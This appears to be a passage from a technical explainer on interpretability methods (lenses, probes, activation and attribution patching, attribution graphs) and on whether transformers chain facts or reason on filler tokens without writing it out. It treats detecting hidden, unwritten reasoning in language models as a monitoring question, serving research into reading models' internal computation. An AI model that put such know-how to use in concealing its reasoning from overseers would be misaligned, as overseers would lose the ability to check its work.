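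J(l) = average of ∂x(t′, L) / ∂x(t, l), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

Here L is the last layer. The readout is softmax( W · Norm[ J(l) · x(i, l) ] ). If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging is meant to find what a vector generally disposes the model to say, now or later, rather than what it leads to in one prompt. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in successively higher layers.

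The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The logit lens's readouts closely match those of the Jacobian lens in the last several layers. The logit lens is less reliable but still useful in practice.

Another way to read a vector is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher might collect vectors from prompts about Stevie Wonder and about other singers, label them, and train the probe to tell them apart. The researcher has to know what to look for, and a probe can succeed for the wrong reason, for instance by recognising the titles of Wonder's songs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) controlled for this well in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They trained probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in sequences like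 "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on sequences like "oil pig pig oil". The two sets of sequences shared no words, so a probe that passed could not have relied on the words themselves.

Researchers can also use a model to put the content of its own vectors into words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copies a vector from one prompt into a second, such as "Tell me facts about X", in place of X. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method first produced Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

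However, the model keeps computing after the insertion and can add information that the vector never contained. Suppose we insert a vector into "The mother of X is" and get "Lula". The vector must have identified Stevie Wonder or his mother, but the model may have looked up the mother's name during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the method shows what later computation can decode from the vector, which may be more than the vector stores.

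### Replacing a vector

Activation patching tests whether the answer depends on a vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt of interest, and the software saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer.
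3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the software overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

To score the result, take the logit difference in each run: the model's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted answer, before softmax. The normalised patching effect is

Effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

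where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. A negative effect means that it pushed the model further away.

Probabilities are easier to understand than logit differences but can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' scores equally, such as a component that favours names in general. However, a patch that merely damages the model will lower the score of the corrupted answer, which looks like progress towards the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

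### A worked example

Take these two prompts:

Clean: "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" (Lula)

Corrupted: "The mother of the singer of 'Imagine' is" (Julia, the mother of John Lennon)

We assume that both titles have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up, and that the model has 40 layers. The numbers below are invented. In the clean run, "Lula" scores 14 and "Julia" 10, a logit difference of +4. In the corrupted run, they score 9 and 13, a difference of −4. We then patch the whole residual stream, either at the title or at the last token, "is", in layer 5 or layer 30.

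| Patched position | Layer | Logit difference after patching | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | +3.6 | 0.95 |
| Title | 30 | −3.6 | 0.05 |
| Last token | 5 | −4.0 | 0.00 |
| Last token | 30 | +3.2 | 0.90 |

The 0.95 is almost guaranteed, because the prompts differ only in their titles and by layer 5 almost no information has left the title's columns. It mainly confirms that the experiment works. The zero at the last token is consistent with this, since no information about the song has arrived there yet.

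By layer 30 the pattern has reversed. The last token's vector now holds enough information for the model to favour "Lula", and patching the title has little effect. Stevie Wonder may still be readable from the title's vector, but the last token has already received the necessary information from the title's lower layers, and a patch in layer 30 leaves those layers corrupted.

So the information moved from the title to the last token somewhere between layers 5 and 30. Patching the layers in between would narrow this down. If the effect at the title fell from 0.9 to 0.1 between layers 16 and 19 while the effect at the last token rose by as much, the information would have moved in those layers. If both effects were low at layer 18, the information would probably be at another token by then, perhaps the closing quotation mark.

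None of this shows what information crossed. It could have been the song, the singer or the finished answer, each of which implies a different route. To test whether it was the finished answer, one can run another prompt, "The birthplace of the singer of 'Superstition' is" (Saginaw), and patch the title's vectors from just below the crossing into the "Imagine" prompt, which asks for a mother. If the model now answers "Saginaw", the title's columns had already completed both hops. If it answers "Lula", they supplied only the song or the singer, and the model looked up the mother afterwards.

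To separate the singer's effect on the answer from the song's, we would need to change one and keep the other. The Jacobian lens lets us do this because it assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. In the clean run, we can measure how far the vector points along "Stevie" and along "Lennon", swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the answer changes to "Julia" while the rest of the vector still represents "Superstition", the model was using the singer.

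### What the choice of prompts decides

Patching traces only the information that differs between the two prompts. Both prompts in the example ask for a mother, so the experiment cannot find where the model represents the relation. Changing "mother" to "father" and keeping the song would trace it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it represents the landmark.

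The direction of the patch also matters. The worked example copied clean activations into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the prompts differ in both the song and the relation, and the second hop needs both "Stevie Wonder" and "mother". Restoring only one of them won't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one will disrupt it. If instead two attention heads each carry the singer's name and either is enough, restoring one head brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss the relevant parts in one of these cases.

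Some early experiments corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can put the model in states it never reaches on real text. They used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on it. When noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the activations that normally control these heads then recovered less than half as much of the logit difference as it did when the prompt was corrupted by exchanging the names, which leaves an ordinary sentence. The noise had removed the information and also disrupted the copying mechanism.

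Using two natural prompts reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the patched run above, the title's vector comes from a sentence about one song and its neighbours come from a sentence about another, so the combination may be abnormal even though each part is normal. A result is more convincing if the model switches cleanly to the answer expected from the patch than if its answer just gets worse.

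### Testing a connection

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it cannot show which connection carried the effect. Path patching isolates the connection between one sender and one receiver. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researchers run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from another prompt and all other attention heads frozen at their original values, and record what the receiver would have computed. They then rerun the original prompt with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and measure the answer. The feed-forward blocks are recomputed in both runs, so a "direct" path here can pass through them but not through other attention heads.

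This can distinguish two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. The Stevie Wonder feature might affect the answer only through a later head that copies it, or it might affect the answer directly while the later head strengthens or weakens the effect. Cutting the direct path would change the answer only in the second case.

Attention knockout, a coarser test, stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers, for example by blocking the last token from attending to the title in layers 15 to 20. If the model then fails, the answer needed information that passed between those positions in those layers. If it still succeeds, the information may have moved in an earlier layer, as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) warns about its own knockouts. It may also have travelled through a third, unblocked position, such as the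 closing quotation mark.

A KV-cache transplant closes the first of these gaps by replacing, in every layer at once, the keys and values that later positions read from a given position. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, use it on rows of dots between a question and its answer. They choose two questions that have the same form but different intermediate results, such as adding the same number to two different numerical facts. They run the model on the first question and save the keys and values at the dots. Then they run it on the second question, substitute the saved keys and values at the dots, and check whether the answer moves towards the first question's answer.

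The transplant thus replaces all the information that later positions could get directly from the dots. The rest of the calculation is the same in both questions, so the researchers know which wrong answer to expect. If the model gives that answer, the dots carried the intermediate result or something that determines it.

One can also use the cache to study delayed effects. In one test, Zhang, Shen and colleagues skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt and switched it back on while the model generated its answer. Any disturbance in the generated text must then come from skipping the layer at earlier positions.

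### Mapping a whole route

Running a knockout for every pair of positions gives an information-flow graph. Each node is a position, and each arrow shows how much worse the answer gets when the later position cannot attend to the earlier one. A prompt of 200 tokens has 19,900 such pairs, so the graph is slow to compute and almost impossible to read. Grouping the tokens into ten sentences leaves only 45 pairs between different sentences, but the graph then no longer shows which words mattered.

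Attention weights are easy to obtain because the model already computes them, but they don't fully show what information moves between tokens, since what a head adds also depends on the value vectors. A weight of 0.8 on a position with a value vector near zero adds almost nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a position with a large value vector may change the answer. Attention sinks are an extreme case. Because the weights must sum to one, heads often put the excess weight on tokens from which they take no useful information.

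In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) multiply the attention weight between each pair of tokens by the gradient, which is how much the model's prediction error would change if the weight changed slightly. They ignore the sign, average over heads, and pool the results into blocks for the question, each written step and the final summary. In the models they tested, the final summary depended less on the earlier steps when the answer was wrong. This method is practical for long chains of thought. It indicates which steps influence others but not what information passes between them, and the pooling would probably dilute the effect of a single decisive word.

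Attribution graphs use features as their nodes. To build one, researchers first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks that expresses each block's output as a sum of a few recognisable features. They then fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. This makes each feature's direct effect on later features linear, so they can calculate all the connections and keep the strongest. For the "Superstition" prompt, such a graph might show an arrow from the song to Stevie Wonder, and arrows from Stevie Wonder and "mother" to "Lula".

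The graph is the closest thing to a written account of the hidden steps, but it describes the stand-in, which only approximates the real model. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also cannot show why the last token read from the title. It is best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the same features in the original model.

### Present but unused, used but unseen

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a clear case in which information was readable in a model's activations but not used for one of its tasks. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and set it different tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all of them. After the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García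 Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Reading the activations alone would have revealed the same word in both tasks, but not that only the choice of author depended on it.

The model continued the passage in Spanish even after the researchers changed a representation of the passage's language. It must have used the fact that the passage was in Spanish, but it did not rely on that representation to do so. A failed intervention therefore rules out only the particular vector or direction tested, and the model may hold the same information in another form.

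If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the patched vector may still have held the relevant information, because models can have backup pathways. *PatchLens* (2026), a plain-language introduction to these tools, overlooks this when it says the information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when a researcher disables the head that usually does it. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. Backups usually leave some trace of the original effect, but a researcher looking for large effects could miss it.

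A signal spread over many positions is just as easy to miss. Suppose fifty dots each carry a copy of the same intermediate result, and a later head averages them. Patching one dot changes the average by 2%, so a sweep over single positions will find fifty negligible effects, even though patching all fifty together would reverse the answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore patches whole groups of positions: the question, the filler-like tokens such as line breaks, and then both.

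Layers can also act jointly. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL at once, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. They caution against attributing the result to the middle layer of the group. Patching layers together detects more than patching them one at a time, but it locates the effect less precisely.

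### The cost of a sweep

With 60 layers and a prompt of 200 tokens, there are 12,000 cells to patch. Patching each one separately takes 12,000 runs, plus one clean and one corrupted run, for a single pair of prompts. Averaging over 50 pairs takes about 600,000 runs, and testing each of 64 heads per layer separately takes about 768,000 runs per pair. Single neurons are far more numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, counting each neuron once per token.

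Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces and refining only where something shows up. Dividing the 60 layers into six blocks and the prompt into ten segments takes 60 runs. The other way to save is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch without running it:

Estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is an activation in the run that we would patch, a′ is its replacement value, and M is the logit difference. The gradient ∂M/∂a measures how fast M changes as the activation starts to change. Multiplying it by a′ − a estimates the total change in M, not yet divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Two forward passes supply all the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so three passes replace the 12,000 runs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes an extension that scores the connections between components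 in the same way.

The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly, and attention often breaks this assumption. For example, a head might score the title 8 points above the only alternative, which gives the title 99.97% of the weight. Swapping in the other prompt's activation would put the title 2 points below the alternative and cut its weight to 12%. But near the starting point the weight barely changes with the score, so the gradient predicts a drop of only a third of a percentage point, and the estimate would miss an important connection.

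Kramár and colleagues identify this and cancellation as common causes of missed components. In cancellation, an activation might raise the right answer's score by 5 points directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate puts the reduction at 5 instead of 4, the total is zero. Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly before applying the gradient, and repeats the backward pass with each layer blocked in turn so that the opposing effects no longer cancel. They then run real patches on the highest-ranked candidates.

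Exact patches of some components can also help correct attribution patching's estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that within one prompt, the estimates for many components are off in the same direction. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, some of them chosen as a representative sample, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

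When looking for hidden reasoning, missed components are a more serious problem than false alarms. A researcher can quickly expose a false alarm with an exact patch, but has no reason to patch a component whose estimated effect is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues deal with this by patching random groups of the components that their method ranked low. If these patches have little effect, they can put a statistical limit on how large an effect they are likely to have missed.

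## How does a transformer chain several facts in one pass?

According to the best-supported account, a transformer completes a prompt like "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" in three stages when it answers without writing out intermediate steps. In the early to middle layers, the column for the last token of "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon, the bridge entity. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last token of the prompt. In the later layers, the last column combines that information with "spouse" to produce the answer, Yoko Ono.

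This is close to the first of the two earlier sketches for "Superstition". Researchers had good evidence for it by mid-2024. Since then, they have mostly studied when a model uses this pathway and why models so often fail to join two facts they can recall separately.

### The first evidence

In the 2024 study behind the "Superstition" prompt, Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models.

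For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or the word "singer" to "plagiarist", and checked whether the score was higher for the original description. By chance it would be higher half the time. When they changed the song, the original description scored higher at the best layer for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest.

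To test the second hop, they shifted the vector at the same token slightly in the direction that raises Stevie Wonder's score. If the model uses the bridge entity, this should move its predictions for the two-hop prompt closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where chance would again give 50%. Unlike the first hop, the second did not improve with model size.

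The smallest model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, where chance would give 25%. The study's abstract reports more than 80% of prompts for certain types of question, but the threshold it used for the two hops together was 64%, which is 80% of 80%. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types met that threshold.

Both tests measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one, and neither requires the model to answer correctly. They are good evidence that the pathway exists in these models, but much weaker evidence of how often it determines the answer.

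### A first hop that comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each stage happens. They started with 82,020 two-hop questions and, for each model, removed those it could answer with part of the question missing. For example, they dropped a question if the model completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of 'Imagine' is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly by itself.

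They read the vectors with Patchscopes, which lets the model describe a vector in words. The table gives results for four of their six models. Each layer number is the first layer at which Patchscopes found the entity, averaged over correctly answered questions. The last column gives the share of failures that a second experiment, described below, could repair.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity first found at end of description | Answer first found at last token | Failures repaired (patch at description / last token) |
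|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared first and the answer appeared later, at a different position. To test whether information moved between the two positions, Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the end of the description, seven layers at a time, and also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of these methods detected this transfer in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered cases, mostly in the middle layers.

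It is less clear what information reaches the last token. In three of the six models, the bridge entity first became readable there slightly later, on average, than the answer did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they do not show the order within any one question. But they leave open the possibility that the last token often receives something closer to the answer than John Lennon's name.

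The failures suggest why a model can know both facts and still get the question wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared around layer 9 when the answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. Information moved to the last token around layer 10 for right answers and between layers 7 and 8 for wrong ones, so for wrong answers it moved, on average, before the bridge entity had appeared. Even if Lennon's name does reach the last token, the computation may already be past the layers that could look up his wife.

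This pattern varied by model, with the bridge entity appearing later in the failures of four models but slightly earlier in those of the other two. The blocking test was also easier to pass for wrong answers, because any change in the generated text counted. That could make the information seem to leave earlier than it did.

To test the explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues invented back-patching. They save the vector at one position in a late layer, say layer 20, then run the same prompt again and insert the vector at the same position in an early layer, say layer 8. The vector then passes through the layers in between a second time. If the model failed because the vector gained the needed information only after the layers that could use it, the model should now succeed. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

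Those percentages are upper bounds, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. With so many attempts, a few successes could come from disturbing the model in a lucky way. Picking the pair also requires knowing the right answer, so back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, as Biran and colleagues point out. But it does show that many of these failures do not come from missing knowledge, since the same weights can produce the right answer to the same prompt when they are applied in a different order.

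### Facts that the model knows but cannot join

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether layer order is the whole problem by trying to put the facts in the right layers. They used invented facts, which a model cannot have seen in its original training.

Researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 made-up chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. They recalled these well and could usually combine them in a written chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one.

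Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts of each chain into the lowest layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the layers above, but this did not help. It was not a perfect test, since training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts. Still, order alone could not have explained accuracy near zero, because about half the chains would have been in the right order if the facts had been scattered across the layers at random. Rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 did not help either, because it learned to do this only for the training questions.

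Models could join the invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also join an invented fact to a real one. After Llama 3 8B had learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real second facts, so its score was a little under a third of what perfect chaining would have achieved.

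The mixed case is the most important result for hidden reasoning because no document had linked the fictional person to Scala's creator. The model could not have memorised the answer, so it must have combined the two facts in its activations.

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the model failed to chain two invented facts because of a mismatch between vectors. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a vector that makes it say "Hay". Later layers need a vector they can use to look up Hay's birthplace, and the two vectors may not be alike. Writing the name down removes the mismatch, because the model then reads "Hay" as input, like any other word.

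In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a mismatch in small models they trained from scratch. Their eight-layer transformer learned 40,000 facts about made-up entities, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of these questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own. After long training, it could use one of them as the first hop of a new question, but it never learned to use one as the second hop.

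The cause was that training never required the upper layers to look up the held-out facts. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A simple linear map can reproduce almost everything the upper layers do in this case. A two-hop question, however, requires them to look up a fact from the bridge entity's vector.

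The team remedied this with recurrent depth, running the same four layers twice so that the layers that look up the first fact also look up the second. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions whose second fact was held out, and reached 84% when both facts were held out. The corresponding figures were 79% and 66% on questions written in ordinary language from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The loop also made the bridge entity's vector in the middle of the network more similar to the same entity's vector near the input. Their similarity rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

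The result supports the idea, raised earlier in connection with GPT-6 Astra, that looping helps a model combine facts it already has. But the models tested had eight layers, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra behaves the same way. The result also changes the explanation for failures to combine facts. A late first hop is a problem when the later layers cannot do the lookup, and their ability to do it depends on the model's training as well as on how many layers remain.

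### Right answers without any chaining

The opposite error is to conclude that a model reasoned when it only remembered the answer. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984. But a model could give the right answer without using 1984 if it has often seen Johansson's name near "United States", or if it guesses a common host country.

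Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test set called SOCRATES to exclude both routes. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared in the same document. For each of 41 models, they removed any question the model could answer without the starting entity, then measured how often it could answer the remaining two-hop questions when it knew both facts.

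Without a chain of thought, the best models scored about 8%. GPT-4o scored 7.6%, compared with 92.8% when it used one. Its score without one varied widely with the type of bridge entity, from 84.5% when the entity was a country to 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score is low because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. The researchers suspect that models do well with countries because their training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined.

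A comparison set with almost the same mix of questions, but without the precautions, gave scores about three times as high. In an older, widely used set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the starting entity and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public collection of training text for 85% of the questions. Much of what earlier studies counted as two-hop reasoning may therefore have been memory. Biran and colleagues' filter, for example, detects when a model can answer without the song or without the word "performer", but it cannot rule out that the model has memorised the answer to the complete question.

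Searching public documents cannot prove that two names never appeared together in a commercial model's training data. OLMo 7B is an open model, so the researchers could check every training sequence in order. OLMo recalled both facts at some point for 110 suitable questions, and it chained them successfully in 13. In 12 of those 13, it learned the single facts before it began to answer the two-hop question. This ability can therefore emerge from ordinary training, though it was rare in this model.

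All these scores come from 2024 models. Astra's results on chains of four or five hops show how much the ability has improved since then, but those questions had no comparable filter against memorised answers.

### Longer chains

Each extra hop can greatly increase the number of training examples a model needs. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". With 500 people and 20 relations, the model learned two-hop questions almost perfectly from 20,000 examples. Three-hop questions took ten times as many examples, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as many, or about two million.

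The main obstacle was the number of possible sequences of relations, not the chains themselves. Each added hop multiplies that number by 20, and the model has to learn to handle every sequence. When Yao and colleagues held the first two relations fixed in the four-hop questions, the original 20,000 examples were enough. Models trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop ones needed only five times the original number of examples for four hops. A large model trained on most of the internet gets a lot of this kind of practice, so the factor of a hundred is a poor guide to what such models can learn.

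The four-hop model followed the chain in order. Yao and colleagues used activation patching to change one intermediate person at a time. Changing the first person affected the answer mainly in layer 1, changing the second did so mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones did so in higher layers. This is the clearest demonstration that a transformer can carry out several dependent lookups on successive layers. All the lookups happened in the last column, perhaps because the questions named the starting person at the very end ("Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?"), so no earlier column had both the person and room to do the lookups.

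They also proved that depth has to grow with the length of the chain, under certain conditions. For a model with L layers, H attention heads, vectors of width d and numbers stored with p bits, a chain of k hops requires

L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

for at least some sets of relations, provided that where the model attends does not depend on the starting entity. The formula is much weaker than it looks. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and vectors of width 768. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the proof would allow a single layer to handle a chain of a million hops. The practical case for needing more layers rests on the experiments.

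In large pretrained models, intermediate facts do not always become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order, with the bridge entity becoming readable at the end of the starting entity's name around layer 5 and the answer at the last token around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at its usual position between layers 5 and 6.

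Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the step-by-step account. In their view, the early layers recall many loosely related things at once, including the eventual answer, and attention in the deeper layers picks out those that fit. Like an intuition, the early recall can bias the answer without being derived from the earlier steps.

In at least some of these cases, there is a simpler explanation: the early answer may be a guess that the model later confirms by another route. The questions were limited to ones that the model answered correctly and for which it knew every single fact, which does not exclude memorised answers or good guesses. If a long question ends by asking for an official language, "English" is a likely answer before the model has completed any step. Patchscopes can also add information that the vector never held. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early activations,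 those at the last tokens mattered more than those at the starting entity in GPT-J, but much less in the stronger Llama 3 8B. Whether or not the early answer is a guess, an observer cannot assume that the model used the entities in the order in which they became readable.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known demonstration in a commercial model is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The study used an attribution graph, whose nodes are recognisable features. One route in the graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

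To test this route on the model itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, without changing the prompt. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

Replacing Texas with California inside the model gives much stronger evidence than finding a readable "Texas" there. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, the replacement should have left the answer unchanged or made it worse. Instead the model answered Sacramento, although the prompt still contained "Dallas" and "capital" and nothing in it pointed to Sacramento. Some later part of the network must therefore take a state and look up its capital.

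But the graph also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. Balesni and colleagues, discussing this case, note that Claude 3.5 Haiku has both genuine two-hop circuits and shortcuts. The swap shows that changing the Texas step can change the answer, but not how much of the original "Austin" came from that step and how much from the shortcut. Sorting answers into reasoned and remembered may therefore be a mistake, since a single answer can be both.

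### The trace to look for

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, compared what happens inside a model when it takes a shortcut and when it composes facts to answer two-hop questions. They counted an answer as a shortcut if the model could still give it with part of the question masked. They counted it as real composition if the model could not, and its written chain of thought named the right bridge entity. For LLaMA 2 7B, this gave 1,878 shortcuts and 328 cases of composition. Over 2,500 other questions met neither definition.

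The researchers first blocked the last token from attending to the starting entity. This cut the probability of the right answer by 40 to 50% in both groups at the most sensitive layers. A map of which positions feed which would therefore look much the same whether the model had reasoned or remembered, because in both cases the last token needs information about the starting entity, such as Machu Picchu or the Eiffel Tower.

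The difference was in what the starting entity's vector contained. The researchers took the 1,000 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest there and counted how many were related to the bridge entity, judging by Wikipedia text about it. In LLaMA 2 7B, the share was 58% for composition and 5% for shortcuts. The share related to the answer hardly differed, at 38% and 35%. They turned this into a score:

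Score = log( share related to bridge entity / share related to answer )

A positive score indicates composition. The average shares above give a score of about 0.4 for composition and −1.9 for shortcuts. The team then taught the model shortcuts by fine-tuning it on text that placed starting entities next to their answers. This removed much of the trace, reducing the bridge entity's share in the composition group from 58% to 27% while the answer's share stayed the same.

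The score sorted about 90% of the questions correctly, but shortcuts are far more common than composition, so even a fairly low error rate mislabels many of them. At the error rates reported for LLaMA 2 7B, the score would label about 470 of the 2,206 questions as composition, and about 182 of those would be shortcuts. The labels it was tested against are also uncertain, because a model can name the right bridge entity in a chain of thought but reach the answer another way when it has to respond immediately.

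For a two-hop question, the bridge entity should be detectable in the early to middle layers at the end of the description that refers to it, even though the prompt never names it. Blocking the last token's access to that position in the middle layers should damage the answer. The most telling test is to replace the bridge entity with another, which should produce the answer that belongs to the replacement, as with Sacramento. If the starting entity comes at the very end of the prompt, all the steps may happen at the last token's position. With more than two hops, the answer may be readable before some of the steps are.

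A model that has memorised the whole chain shows none of these signs of an intermediate step, except that its answer still depends on the starting entity. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it can go straight from the tower to Paris, because the two appear together in many documents. It then has no intermediate representation of France to read or replace, and a detector that finds no hidden step is correct.

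Unfortunately, a step that the method fails to detect looks the same as a memorised answer. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of the description in only 46 to 75% of cases, even among questions that had passed their shortcut filter and that their models answered correctly. Some of the remaining answers were probably memorised, but in other cases the bridge entity may have been present in a form or place that the method could not read. One way to distinguish these cases is to edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Italy. If the model chains the facts, and the edit reaches the layers that the two-hop question uses, its answer should change to Rome. If it has memorised the answer, it will still say Paris.

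## Can reasoning carried on meaningless filler tokens be read?

When the logit lens finds a name in the activations for a written sentence, the name may come from the words in that sentence. Filler tokens avoid this problem. If researchers place the same fifty dots after every question, the dots carry no information about any one question, so anything specific to the question in the dots' activations must have come from the model's own processing.

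A value read from the activations at the filler dots is better evidence of reasoning if it appears in neither the question nor the answer, because the model could copy words from the question without reasoning. To answer "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", for example, the model has to find 35 before it can reach 128. If 35 can be read at the dots, the model must have retrieved it, and if replacing it changes the answer, the model was using it.

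### From no benefit to a large one

The first tests found no benefit from filler tokens. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more tokens to compute over. They replaced the written reasoning with rows of "...", up to the length of the longest chain of thought sampled for the question. Written reasoning had raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 28% to 43%, but the dots did not raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. Kshitij Sachan reported similar results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*.

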